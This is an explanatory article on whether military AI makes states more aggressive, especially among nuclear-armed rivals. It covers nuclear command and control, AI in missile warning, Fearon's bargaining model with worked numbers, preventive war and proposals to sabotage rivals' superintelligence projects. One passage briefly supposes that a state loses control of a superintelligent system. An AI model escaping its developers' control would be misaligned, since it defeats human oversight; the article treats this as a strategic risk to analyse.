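# Artificial intelligence, state aggression and nuclear weapons

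## Nuclear deterrence and the military uses of AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, pick out targets, plan operations and steer uncrewed vehicles. All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their nuclear forces while investing in military AI, according to *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), a report by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Strategists disagree about whether AI can make a state more willing to attack or threaten others, especially in disputes involving nuclear-armed states.

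Aggression here means a state's first use of force, or of threats, to change the existing situation in its favour. Seizing a neighbour's province counts, as does demanding it under threat of bombing, but defending the province or hitting back does not. A state that attacks because it believes its rival is about to is harder to classify, since it uses force first but out of fear, and might have been content to leave things as they were.

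Some nuclear wars would have no aggressor in the ordinary sense. Chernavskikh and Palayer classify nuclear escalation, the step up from conventional war to nuclear use, by intent. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it, inadvertent when a state crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to, and accidental when it results from a mistake or an unauthorised act. Only deliberate escalation clearly fits the definition of aggression. The other two kinds still matter to a would-be aggressor, because fear of an unintended nuclear war gives a state a reason to stay out of crises. A state loses that reason if it trusts its AI systems to prevent such a war.

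### Two rivals

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the other side expect to lose more than it would gain. A threat can also aim to force a change of behaviour, such as withdrawal from an island, which strategists call compellence. Coercion includes both deterrence and compellence.

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each have 100 nuclear missiles, with 80 in silos at known locations and 20 on submarines that the other side cannot find. B could launch a first strike, an attack meant to destroy A's nuclear forces before A can use them. Even if it destroyed every silo, A would still have 20 missiles at sea, enough to wreck B's largest cities. Those missiles give A a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its weapons are sure to survive an attack for it to retaliate. Nothing B could gain would be worth losing those cities. A reasons the same way about attacking B, so neither fires.

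*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) defines strategic stability as a condition in which two sides that both want to avoid war feel no pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. War remains possible, but it should occur only if a state deliberately chooses it because it sees no other answer to a challenge to its core interests.

In a variant of this scenario, B acquires sensors and software good enough to follow A's submarines, and expects to sink them before they can launch more than two missiles. B also has missile defences that might stop those two. A's leaders know that they could lose their whole force within an hour of the first shots, so in a crisis they have a reason to fire early. B's leaders know this, which gives them a reason to strike first. Alternatively, neither side may fire, and B may take a disputed island, betting that A will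 not dare to escalate. The loss of a second-strike capability can therefore lead either to a war started out of fear or to a land grab.

B's tracking system does not even have to work. It is enough that A believes in it, or that B does.

Stability in this sense concerns only the first use of nuclear weapons, and leaves room for a good deal of violence below that threshold. Hays (2026) points out in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, that India and Pakistan have fought large conventional exchanges even though both have nuclear weapons. States also differ on when they would use these weapons. China has declared that it would do so only in response to a nuclear attack, while Russia and the United States keep the option of using them first against some non-nuclear threats. Chernavskikh and Palayer add that a state which thinks its conventional forces are inferior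 may rely more on its nuclear ones to avoid losing a war. An AI advantage in conventional combat could therefore push the weaker side towards nuclear threats.

### From the sensor to the order

Besides surviving missiles, a second strike requires someone to learn of the attack, decide what to do and get an order to the forces. The people, sensors, computers and links that make this possible are called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). American doctrine requires that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work without that order, which Hays describes as the "always/never" rule. The American chain, the best described in public, runs roughly as follows.

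1. Sensors: satellites pick up the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars follow the missile in flight.
2. Assessment: officers and software combine the reports and check whether independent sensors agree. A first conference of commanders judges the warning data.
3. Advice: if a launch looks real, a further conference connects the president with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces. They discuss prepared options and others adapted to the crisis.
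4. Order: the president alone can authorise nuclear use. Once the president has proved his identity, the Pentagon's command centre sends an encrypted message to the forces by several separate routes.
5. Launch: crews check that the order is genuine, and no single person can carry it out alone.
6. Assessment afterwards: commanders find out which forces survived, what the strike did and whom they can still reach, because they may have to control the war or end it.

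Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for missiles launched from submarines or from within the region. The second through fifth steps may all have to fit into that time if the president wants to launch before the enemy's warheads land. The United States deliberately leaves open whether it would do so, wait for the first explosions, or ride out the whole attack before responding. Faster processing with AI is therefore most useful to a state that plans to launch on warning, and much less useful to one that trusts its submarines and can wait. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that in some crises leaders would have days or weeks to deliberate.

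Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, also distinguishes command from NC3. Command is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, and NC3 is the equipment, procedures and people through which he exercises it. An AI system could change what the president believes when he uses his authority without changing the authority itself.

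### Written rules, learned patterns and language models

Computers have been part of this chain almost from the start. In the 1950s the American SAGE air-defence network used large computers to process radar data and guide interceptors, and the early-warning radars that followed relied on automatic signal processing to filter out clutter. By the 1970s, Defense Support Program satellites were recognising missile plumes by their infrared signature. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the US Space Force had retired the last two of these satellites that year.

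Most of this older automation is rule-based. Engineers write down the conditions in advance (if a heat source is this bright and moves like this, raise an alert), and the machine applies them. Such systems can fail badly. Horowitz notes that neither the Soviet warning system behind the 1983 false alarm nor the Soviet semi-automatic launch system that later writers call Dead Hand used machine learning. But when a rule-based system fails, an engineer can in principle find the rule that caused the failure.

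In machine learning, by contrast, engineers show an algorithm many examples, and it adjusts itself until its outputs fit them. The finished system typically returns an answer with a confidence score, for instance that an object is a missile with a probability of 97 per cent. Its reliability depends on how closely the examples resemble the case at hand. This is a particular problem for nuclear warning because, as Horowitz points out, there is no large collection of real nuclear attacks to learn from. Developers would have to train on simulations. Ordinary missile tests and space launches provide plenty of real data on what a launch looks like, but not on the pattern of an actual attack, which matters most.

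Large language models (LLMs) are machine-learning systems trained on enormous amounts of text. They answer questions, summarise reports, draft plans and can act as agents that carry out tasks in several steps. Earlier military AI did one job, such as spotting vehicles in drone footage, whereas developers build LLMs for general use and adapt them afterwards. According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, this lowered the cost of entry for smaller states, which can license a model that they could not afford to build. General tools can also spread without a deliberate decision to adopt them. Installing a radar algorithm in a nuclear headquarters requires such a decision, but a staff officer can paste a chatbot's summary into a briefing without one.

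The meaning of "AI" also changes over time. Horowitz describes people's habit of calling a task AI until computers can do it, then calling it mere programming. Claims that nuclear forces have used AI for decades and that they have barely begun to use it can both be true if the speakers mean different technologies.

### AI in nuclear forces in 2025 and 2026

The clearest documented case is at the start of the chain, in missile warning. On 23 September 2025, the US Space Force accepted for operations a new version of FORGE, the ground software that processes missile-warning data, at Buckley Space Force Base. Oxford (2025), in *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system*, reported that an executive of SciTec, which makes the processing software, described AI and machine learning "throughout the stack" and credited the software with detecting more and stealthier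 threats sooner. The executive gave no figures, and SciTec has a commercial interest in promoting its software. It is also unclear from the announcement how much of the gain comes from machine learning and how much from better traditional image processing.

Even so, the case is hard to reconcile with the common assurance, which Shanahan gave in the same month, that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to integrate AI directly in its NC3 systems. The Pentagon's list of NC3 functions begins with detection and warning. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then the head of STRATCOM, had told senators of opportunities for "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", in testimony that Hays quotes. Hays's description seems more exact. He says STRATCOM is exploring how AI can speed up human decisions, but the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI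 into the critical decision points of NC3. NC3 already includes software that cleans up the warning picture, but no one has shown publicly that it includes software that helps a president choose a response.

Planning is the other documented use. In June 2026 the heads of STRATCOM and of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and equipment, told DefenseScoop that their staffs increasingly use AI and machine learning to plan routes and manage assets (*Combatant commands generating war plans 'faster and sooner' with AI*, 2026). Despite the headline, the examples they gave concern logistics, such as predicting when weather or sea states will slow a movement. Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor, promised that STRATCOM would be "very deliberate" about technology for its nuclear capabilities and would keep a human in the loop. The Belfer Center traces logistics software back to DART,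 a planning tool that the US military fielded in the 1990s.

Intelligence services and their contractors use AI to watch other states' forces. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes Rhombus, which has a $200 million US Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decision-making and has reportedly tracked North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. One of its products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 per cent) proved accurate. That figure means little without knowing how hard the predictions were, because predicting that a quiet base will stay quiet is easier and less important than predicting a rare launch.

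Planned systems go further than those in use. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a Pentagon call for proposals that closed on 24 September 2026, asks companies for software that fuses video, satellite images, radar and classified reports into one constantly updated picture of space and missile threats. Results must appear within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. The software must give reasons and confidence scores with its alerts. It must support workflows in which an analyst takes part in each step, workflows that a human supervises, and fully automated ones. The call concerns threat information and does not mention nuclear launch, but its users would face the same missiles that the nuclear chain has to assess. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reported a similar move in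 industry, where Northrop Grumman announced a missile defence partnership with the AI firm Camgian in July 2026. Missile defence matters to the two-rivals example because better interception reduces the value of a small surviving force.

The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for joint command and control aims to connect sensors and commanders across all the services, with AI organising the incoming information. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) emphasises that one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3 with the rest of the military's networks. Hays describes the programme's current focus as conventional and says the Air Force has not formally brought its own part of the programme into nuclear operations.

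The most specific example outside the United States is Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-armed uncrewed underwater vehicle. According to sources that Chernavskikh and Palayer cite, it will operate autonomously once Russia deploys it. Much less public information exists about what the other nuclear powers do inside their command systems, so the larger amount of evidence about the United States does not show that it is ahead.

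Several other uses remain research or proposals. Hays discusses AI that would model how a crisis might escalate, simulate an adversary's reactions, help to authenticate orders, reroute communications under jamming, and estimate which forces survived an attack. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has worked on autonomous agents to defend military networks against cyberattack, and these agents could also protect nuclear command networks. Armed forces already use AI to predict when equipment will need maintenance. This could keep more launchers ready, though there is little public evidence of its use on nuclear weapons. Hays reports that most analysts would confine AI to supporting roles and give it no part in launch authority. Just over half of the nuclear-armed states have said they will keep human control over nuclear use.

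### Why conventional forces matter

Most military AI has no formal connection to nuclear weapons. The American Maven system, which began in 2017 as a project to recognise objects in surveillance footage, now supports targeting. Israel has used the Lavender and Gospel systems to process imagery and intercepted communications for strikes, and Ukraine has combined commercial satellite images with classified intelligence to find Russian troops. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets in the 2026 war against Iran, which made targeting much faster.

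These systems affect the nuclear balance in two ways, and the more direct one is physical. Conventional and nuclear forces share equipment, which specialists call entanglement. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launcher can fire missiles with either type of warhead. Hays notes that even a satellite network the United States certified for nuclear command has mostly carried conventional traffic. Chernavskikh and Palayer give the example of an AI-assisted cyberattack on a space system that serves both purposes. The attacker may want only to blind a conventional army, while the victim sees an attack on its nuclear deterrent and responds accordingly. A drone or sensor network that searches for conventionally armed submarines or truck-mounted missiles might also find nuclear-armed ones without any change to the hardware, and the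 country that owns them cannot know which kind is being sought.

Shanahan argues that AI in intelligence, surveillance and conventional planning will also shape nuclear decisions indirectly, through the information it supplies, and that leaders may not know this has happened. He counts more than 100 NC3 systems in the US Air Force alone, and a far larger number of ordinary systems feed them or could. He worries especially about LLMs, whose summaries can pass from one staff paper to the next until no one remembers where a judgement came from, and he wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. His low opinion of the models' reliability dates from 2025, and they have improved a great deal since. Better models do not solve the problem of losing track of a judgement's source, and they may make it worse, because people check a reliable source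 less often.

Speed complicates the matter further. In June 2026 Correll praised AI for letting his command "accelerate decision loops" faster than America's adversaries. Two months later, as Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* records, he warned that adversaries may use AI to speed up their targeting in ways that shorten decision times and raise the risk of escalation. Both statements are reasonable, and a rival in Moscow or Beijing could say the same, because each side wants this advantage for itself and fears it in the other.

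### Three views

Analysts draw three main conclusions. Some hold that AI encourages aggression, because it makes force easier and quicker to use, exposes forces that rivals thought were hidden, and makes leaders overconfident. Others hold that AI makes relations between rivals more stable, because better warning and surveillance reduce the risk of surprise and error. Sceptics think that AI changes little by itself, and that political aims and survivable nuclear forces will still determine who attacks whom. Much of the disagreement is about questions that evidence can at least inform: whether making force easier to use leads to more wars, whether AI can find submarines and mobile missiles, and whether its warnings and advice mislead the people who receive them. Other questions are how AI models behave in simulated crises, whether an automated launch system would make an aggressor's nuclear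 threats more believable, how AI affects the spread of nuclear weapons, and whether governments will keep their promises of human control once a rival seems to be moving faster.

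## The case that AI makes states more aggressive

Analysts who think AI encourages aggression generally expect leaders to choose war more often, either because AI makes an attack look winnable with few losses and little expense or because a rival's AI makes waiting look dangerous. Few expect a machine to make the decision. The simplest argument is that when drones and software do work that soldiers used to do, a government that attacks loses fewer of its own people, spends less on each target it hits and has less to explain to its voters. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, drew on interviews with senior national security figures, who feared that AI would make war less politically damaging for governments and make "riskless warfare" normal. Their fears do not show that a state has ever started a war because force had become easier to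 use.

Making attacks cheaper for one government does not necessarily lead to more wars, because it also changes what its opponent will give up to avoid being attacked.

### War as a failed bargain

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that because war costs both sides something, two governments that could foresee its result would both do better to agree on that result without fighting. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why they failed to reach such a deal, not just that the attacker expected to gain.

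Suppose that A and B dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. The winner of a war would take all of it. A would win with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and each would lose 10 from the fighting itself. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A prefers a deal to war if it gets more than 50, and B prefers a deal if it gets more than 30, which leaves A less than 70. Every division that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better than war for both, and the width of that range, 20, is the sum of the two sides' losses from fighting.

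Suppose that AI cuts A's cost from 10 to 2 and changes nothing else. War is then worth 58 to A, so the range narrows to between 58 and 70, but a deal is still possible. Even if war cost A nothing, a range from 60 to 70 would remain, because B would still want to avoid its own losses. Fearon finds more generally that lower costs for an attacker narrow the range without removing it.

A lower cost of fighting can explain a threat, but it cannot explain a war by itself. If A starts with 55 of the territory, it has no reason to fight while war is worth only 50 to it, and B can ignore its demands. Once war is worth 58, A can credibly demand more, and B will give up some land rather than fight. A can also make credible threats in smaller disputes. If it fought over an island worth 15, it would expect a net loss at the old cost of 10 (0.6 × 15 − 10 = −1) and a net gain at the new cost of 2 (0.6 ×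 15 − 2 = 7). Such demands are also aggression, and anyone who tests this view by counting wars will miss them.

A war becomes possible when A also overrates its chances. Suppose A believes it would win with probability 0.8, while B correctly believes A's probability of winning is 0.6. A now thinks war is worth 78 and will accept nothing less, but B will concede at most 70.

| | A's cost of war | A's estimate of its chance | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Room for a deal |
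|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 0.6 | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Cheaper force | 2 | 0.6 | 58 | 70 | 12 |
| Overconfidence | 10 | 0.8 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Cheaper force and overconfidence | 2 | 0.8 | 78 | 70 | None |

At the old cost of fighting, A could overrate its chances by up to 20 percentage points and there would still be a deal both sides would accept. At the new cost, the limit is 12 points. In this account, the main danger of lowering the cost of force is that it leaves less room for misjudgement.

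Fearon then explains why governments with different estimates do not simply share their information. Each has private information about its own strength and a reason to misrepresent it, since a state that looks strong gets better terms. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's army. Japan could not change their minds by announcing its strength, because they would not have believed it, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

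AI fits this pattern unusually well. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI capability as analysts count planes or missiles, and that existing measurements are imprecise and often wrong. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, adds that satellites can show the size of a data centre but not which algorithms run inside it. He notes that spies in a rival's leading project would help, so the uncertainty depends partly on how good the spying is.

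### Expecting a quick victory

States have often been overconfident in the way that A is in the example. Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst, argues in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* that wars often begin when an aggressor thinks it has found a way to win fast, frequently through a new technology that it believes it has mastered before its enemy. In 1914, Germany trusted its railways and industry to beat France before it turned on Russia. After his success in France, Hitler sent troops deep into the Soviet Union in 1941 without winter coats. Advocates of strategic bombing expected it to terrorise populations into submission, and it did not. O'Hanlon finds similar overconfidence in Korea, in the American reliance on helicopters and bombing in Vietnam, in the "shock and awe" of Iraq in 2003, and in Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. He thinks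 AI is especially likely to encourage such overconfidence because it speeds up operations and attacks on command systems, so a leader might imagine removing the enemy's leadership in a single attack.

These cases show that overconfidence often comes before a long war, but they are weaker evidence that technology causes the overconfidence. O'Hanlon suggests that Putin became overconfident because Russia seized Crimea easily in 2014, which has little to do with new weapons. He also does not list the times a state acquired an impressive new technology and did not go to war. Fearon similarly notes that Europe's leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, but had lived in peace with the same railways and guns until that July.

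*Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, by Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution, describes a game that put players on the brink of nuclear war with no clear way to calm the crisis or to win. The organisers gave some players a cyber capability against the enemy's nuclear command system and warned that its scope and duration were uncertain. Players discounted the uncertainty. Those who overrated the capability were more likely to strike first at nuclear arsenals, especially if they knew little about nuclear strategy. The game concerned cyber weapons rather than AI, and because its designers left players with few attractive choices, it is weak evidence of how often leaders would face such a situation. It suggests that people with no good options become less critical of a tool that seems to offer one, and that a written warning may not help much.

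### Closing windows

Even without overconfidence, two states that agree on the odds of winning a war can still fight if they expect those odds to change. Writers on AI often treat separately two situations in which a state expects to become relatively weaker. In one, a leader in AI expects its advantage to fade as others copy it, and sees a chance to attack before that happens. In the other, a state expects a rival to pull ahead and wants to act while it still can. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, describe both the temptation to secure the advantages of AI by war and the temptation to deny them to a rival.

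A numerical example shows the logic of Fearon's model. Suppose the territory yields 100 this year and 100 next year, a war fought now decides who gets both years' yield, and fighting costs each side 10. B has a 0.7 chance of winning now, but A is close to an AI breakthrough that will cut that chance to 0.1 next year. If B attacks now, it expects 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If it waits, A can offer it at most this year's 100. Next year war will be worth 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 to B, so A will be able to demand everything. Waiting therefore gets B at most 100, so it attacks.

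Both sides could have done better by avoiding this war. A expects only 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 from it and would promise B 140 of the 200 to prevent it. But B has no reason to believe that A will keep the promise next year, when nothing will force it to. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. The declining state attacks because it expects to dislike the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear invasion. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

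In this example, B would do better to wait if its losses from fighting exceeded 40, even if it knew what was coming. Losses in a war with a nuclear-armed rival could be far greater than the value of the whole disputed prize, so the argument holds only if the rival will not answer the attack with nuclear weapons or the stake is as large as national survival.

Some writers think that advanced AI supplies the larger stake. They mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most tasks, and superintelligence, which would be vastly better than people at nearly all of them. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster, so that a century of normal progress arrives within a decade, while navies are still deploying submarines designed for the old pace. Delaney estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that a state would gain a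 decisive advantage if it were the only one to develop superintelligence. A reader who had studied the question put the chance below 10 per cent. Neither estimate rests on data, and the gap between them suggests how little anyone knows about the size of the shift.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage argues that the speed of change in AI could also make states more aggressive. In the Cold War, governments had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction, in which both sides have a second-strike capability, and to build diplomacy around them. The balance in AI could change within weeks or months, so a state that fears falling behind may think it has very little time to act. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would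 make a crisis there more likely to escalate into war.

### Sabotage as deterrence

The most discussed proposal in this area is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. It assumes that states will attack preventively and tries to base stability on that threat. The paper considers a state that races for a monopoly on superintelligence. If that state loses control of the system, every other state is in danger. If it keeps control, it can dictate to the others, perhaps with weapons that make their nuclear forces useless. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whether or not they expect the state to keep control.

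Rivals also have the means, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. A rival could begin with espionage and covert sabotage, as in the Stuxnet operation against Iran's uranium enrichment, and then move to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and, at the extreme, wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. They argue that defence is impractical, since data centres above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles, and underground ones would take three to five times as long to build and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which no state would bid for dominance because it would expect its rivals to disable the project first.

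This is meant to deter aggression, but it also gives governments a standing reason to use force first against a country that has attacked nobody. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the risk and want rivals to agree on what each step of escalation means, place data centres far from cities and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. Without such measures, they concede, even rumours that a rival is fortifying its data centres could cause alarm.

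They also cite precedents. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. These cases show that fanatics are not the only people who consider preventive attacks. But neither attack took place, even though the feared weapon was much better understood than superintelligence is.

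Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that the threat to sabotage a rival's AI projects is credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious threshold for striking. If he is right, sabotage will not slow the AI race, but leaders also have less reason to attempt a preventive war. The remaining danger is that a leader wrongly believes a limited strike would work.

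Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to picture a nuclear power going to war over activity that looks harmless, and they note that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they add that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government would be more likely to take such a risk if it could see that a rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. Karl Mueller, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might be content to let American firms reach AGI first, then steal what it could and put the technology to better use. If so, it would not want to destroy American laboratories.

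Others want to set rules for the use of force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, permits narrowly targeted airstrikes on superintelligence projects as a last resort once diplomacy has failed, and requires them to stop when the threat is gone. With a published rule, governments would at least know in advance which act would bring an attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) instead addresses the commitment problem directly by examining how the United States could credibly promise not to trample others if it gained a decisive advantage. It concludes that such promises might reassure rivals who are unsure of American intentions, but would be hard to make believable to rivals already convinced of the worst.

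### Racing and insecurity

In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Singer (2026) argues that AI makes human decisions for war more likely through arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed. Peter W. Singer, whose books appear on US military reading lists, wrote the article for the online publication AI Frontiers. He considers it very unlikely that any leader would hand a nuclear decision to a computer.

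Singer argues that governments used to tolerate being behind in an arms race. Between 1908 and 1912 Britain launched 29 large warships and Germany only 17, yet Germany could still fight the Royal Navy to a draw at Jutland in 1916. China has deterred the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against 3,700. In AI, by contrast, policymakers appear to regard second place as total and possibly permanent defeat, so each side spends more and feels less safe. When the Chinese firm DeepSeek released its R1 model, American commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment".

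Singer's evidence for this attitude is largely official rhetoric, such as Putin's 2017 remark that the leader in AI would rule the world. Such statements are easy to make, and people who want larger budgets have reason to make them. Singer himself notes that arms races encourage exaggeration, and recalls the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead.

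An arms race also does not explain a war by itself. Fearon makes this objection to the story in which one state arms, its neighbour becomes afraid and one of them attacks. The story does not explain why the first state, if it foresaw the attack, did not offer a deal to prevent it. If it did not foresee the attack, the cause was miscalculation. In this account, racing can still contribute to war by making power shift faster, by adding to the secrecy that leads to wrong estimates, or by using up goodwill that a settlement would need.

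*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the choice to race as a trust dilemma. If building superintelligence carries a real chance of war or of losing control, both the United States and China would prefer that neither built it, but each will build it if it expects the other to. Talking ought to solve this, and the paper considers public promises and conditional commitments, but it concedes that no realistic promise can change the calculation of a government that thinks its survival is at stake.

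### Less time to bargain

Finding a deal takes time, because governments have to make offers, send signals and check whether the other side means what it says. Miles Brundage fears a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010, in which automated systems respond to one another faster than leaders can follow and hotlines are too slow. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, mention that it might begin with an unpredictable encounter between autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles, or with an automated reply to a cyberattack. Such a war might have no aggressor, though Mueller considers the historical evidence strong that wars do not start by accident.

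Speed is more closely linked to deliberate attack if it gives an advantage to the side that moves first. Suppose that A would win with probability 0.65 if it struck first and only 0.5 if B did. At the original cost of 10 each, A will refrain from attacking if it gets more than 55, and B will refrain if A gets less than 60, which leaves a small range of stable deals. If A's cost falls to 2, A needs more than 63, which B will not concede. No stable deal then exists, even though both sides know the odds.

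Fearon doubts that pure cases of this sort occur. He thinks an advantage in striking first mostly aggravates other causes of war. He also points out that some offensive technologies make battles more decisive in either direction. An attacker then risks total defeat, which may make a cautious government less willing to fight. AI could plausibly have that effect if neither side knew how its systems would perform against the other's.

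Singer's example of speed is the hypersonic glide missile, which can manoeuvre around sensors and, he says, cuts the time for a nuclear decision to less than ten minutes. That is a serious loss, but AI is only a small part of the cause. Missiles launched from nearby submarines already leave only minutes, as Hays notes, and they did so long before modern AI. Edward Geist, a nuclear specialist at RAND, raised an early version of the worry in a World Economic Forum article (2018). He said new AI capabilities might persuade people that they will lose if they hesitate, and give them "itchier trigger fingers". On his account, AI could make war more likely while humans were still formally in control.

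### Which premises are empirical

The arithmetic above follows from its assumptions, but several of them could be false of real governments.

- AI lowers the attacker's own costs. It may not, if the defender has cheap drones and good targeting too.
- Leaders count those costs when they decide on war. Some care far more about territory, prestige or staying in power.
- Leaders overrate AI, and do so more than they overrated earlier technologies.
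- AI can move the balance of power far enough, and fast enough, to make waiting dangerous. For nuclear-armed states this depends largely on whether it can find hidden submarines and missiles.
- Rivals notice the shift in time to act on it, or wrongly believe that they have noticed one.
- Automated systems really do leave leaders with less time than they had before.

Most of these premises are about AI giving leaders a motive for force, which Mueller treats as the first of two conditions for war. The second is that deterrence fails, so that leaders also judge an attack worth its risks. He stresses that what leaders believe about AI matters more than what it can do.

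In a recent essay for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even a very advanced AI would not let a state be confident of disarming a well-prepared nuclear rival. He guesses that a leader who came to believe that AI made this possible would still be unlikely to launch a planned first strike. He is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to shoot. He also thinks the first state to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize marginal territory, including some that a nuclear power cares about but would not risk its cities for. Better targeting could help China, he says, if it tried to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

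## The case that AI steadies rivals or changes little

Some analysts think AI can make rivals less likely to attack one another, while sceptics think political aims and fear of the consequences matter far more than AI does.

### Time to think

A government that is sure it can retaliate after a nuclear attack can wait before responding to a warning. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), published by War on the Rocks, that AI could reduce nuclear risk in this way if governments used it properly, by improving early warning and making second-strike forces more resilient. Suppose a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive and officers need ten minutes to compare satellite and radar reports. If software cut that to three, the president would have seven more minutes to call the other government or ask for a second opinion. If he also trusted his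 submarines and communications to survive, he would not need to fire before the warheads landed, and he could find out whether the alarm was false before retaliating. An earlier article in War on the Rocks (2022) suggested that AI and autonomy might also reduce the fear of decapitation, a strike that kills a country's leaders before they can order retaliation.

The extra minutes help only if the government uses them to deliberate. A staff that finishes its assessment seven minutes early may just present the strike options that much sooner, and STRATCOM's commander has praised AI for speeding up decisions. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) also supports using AI in early warning to prevent escalation, but only if governments first understand the risks better.

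Using AI to protect networks is less controversial. Cyberattackers now have a structural advantage because defenders struggle with the scale and speed required. RAND researchers expect AI to ease both problems and make military networks more resilient in the long term, though attackers will always get into some of them, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. A leader who trusts his command links to survive a cyberattack is less likely to mistake an outage for the start of a war. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon is working on AI for NC3 cybersecurity, although nuclear uses in general are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Long-term improvements may not help much in a crisis this year, however,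 and an attacker who expects a rival's defences to improve has a reason to act before they do.

AI could also make a defender's threats more believable. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, points out that fast, large-scale strikes are harder for an attacker to block, which makes the threat of punishment more credible. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2023) mentions that robots might also make promises to defend allies more credible, since a government may find it easier to keep them if it need not risk its own soldiers.

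But deterrence also requires reassuring the other side that it will not be punished if it holds back. Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, argues that autonomy and speed weaken this reassurance, because a rival may doubt that anyone could call off an automated response once it had begun. Governments also find it harder to show off an algorithm than a missile, because revealing how targeting software works helps an enemy defeat it.

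### Sorting uses by risk

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on security and technology, thinks it makes little sense to be for or against AI in nuclear forces as a whole. He treats AI as one more way to program computers, which nuclear forces use almost everywhere. Nobody seriously proposes letting a chatbot launch missiles or objects to autocomplete in a staff report. For the hard cases in between, he gives six conditions, each of which makes a use less risky. He does not weigh them against one another, but suggests counting how many a use meets and being more cautious when it meets few.

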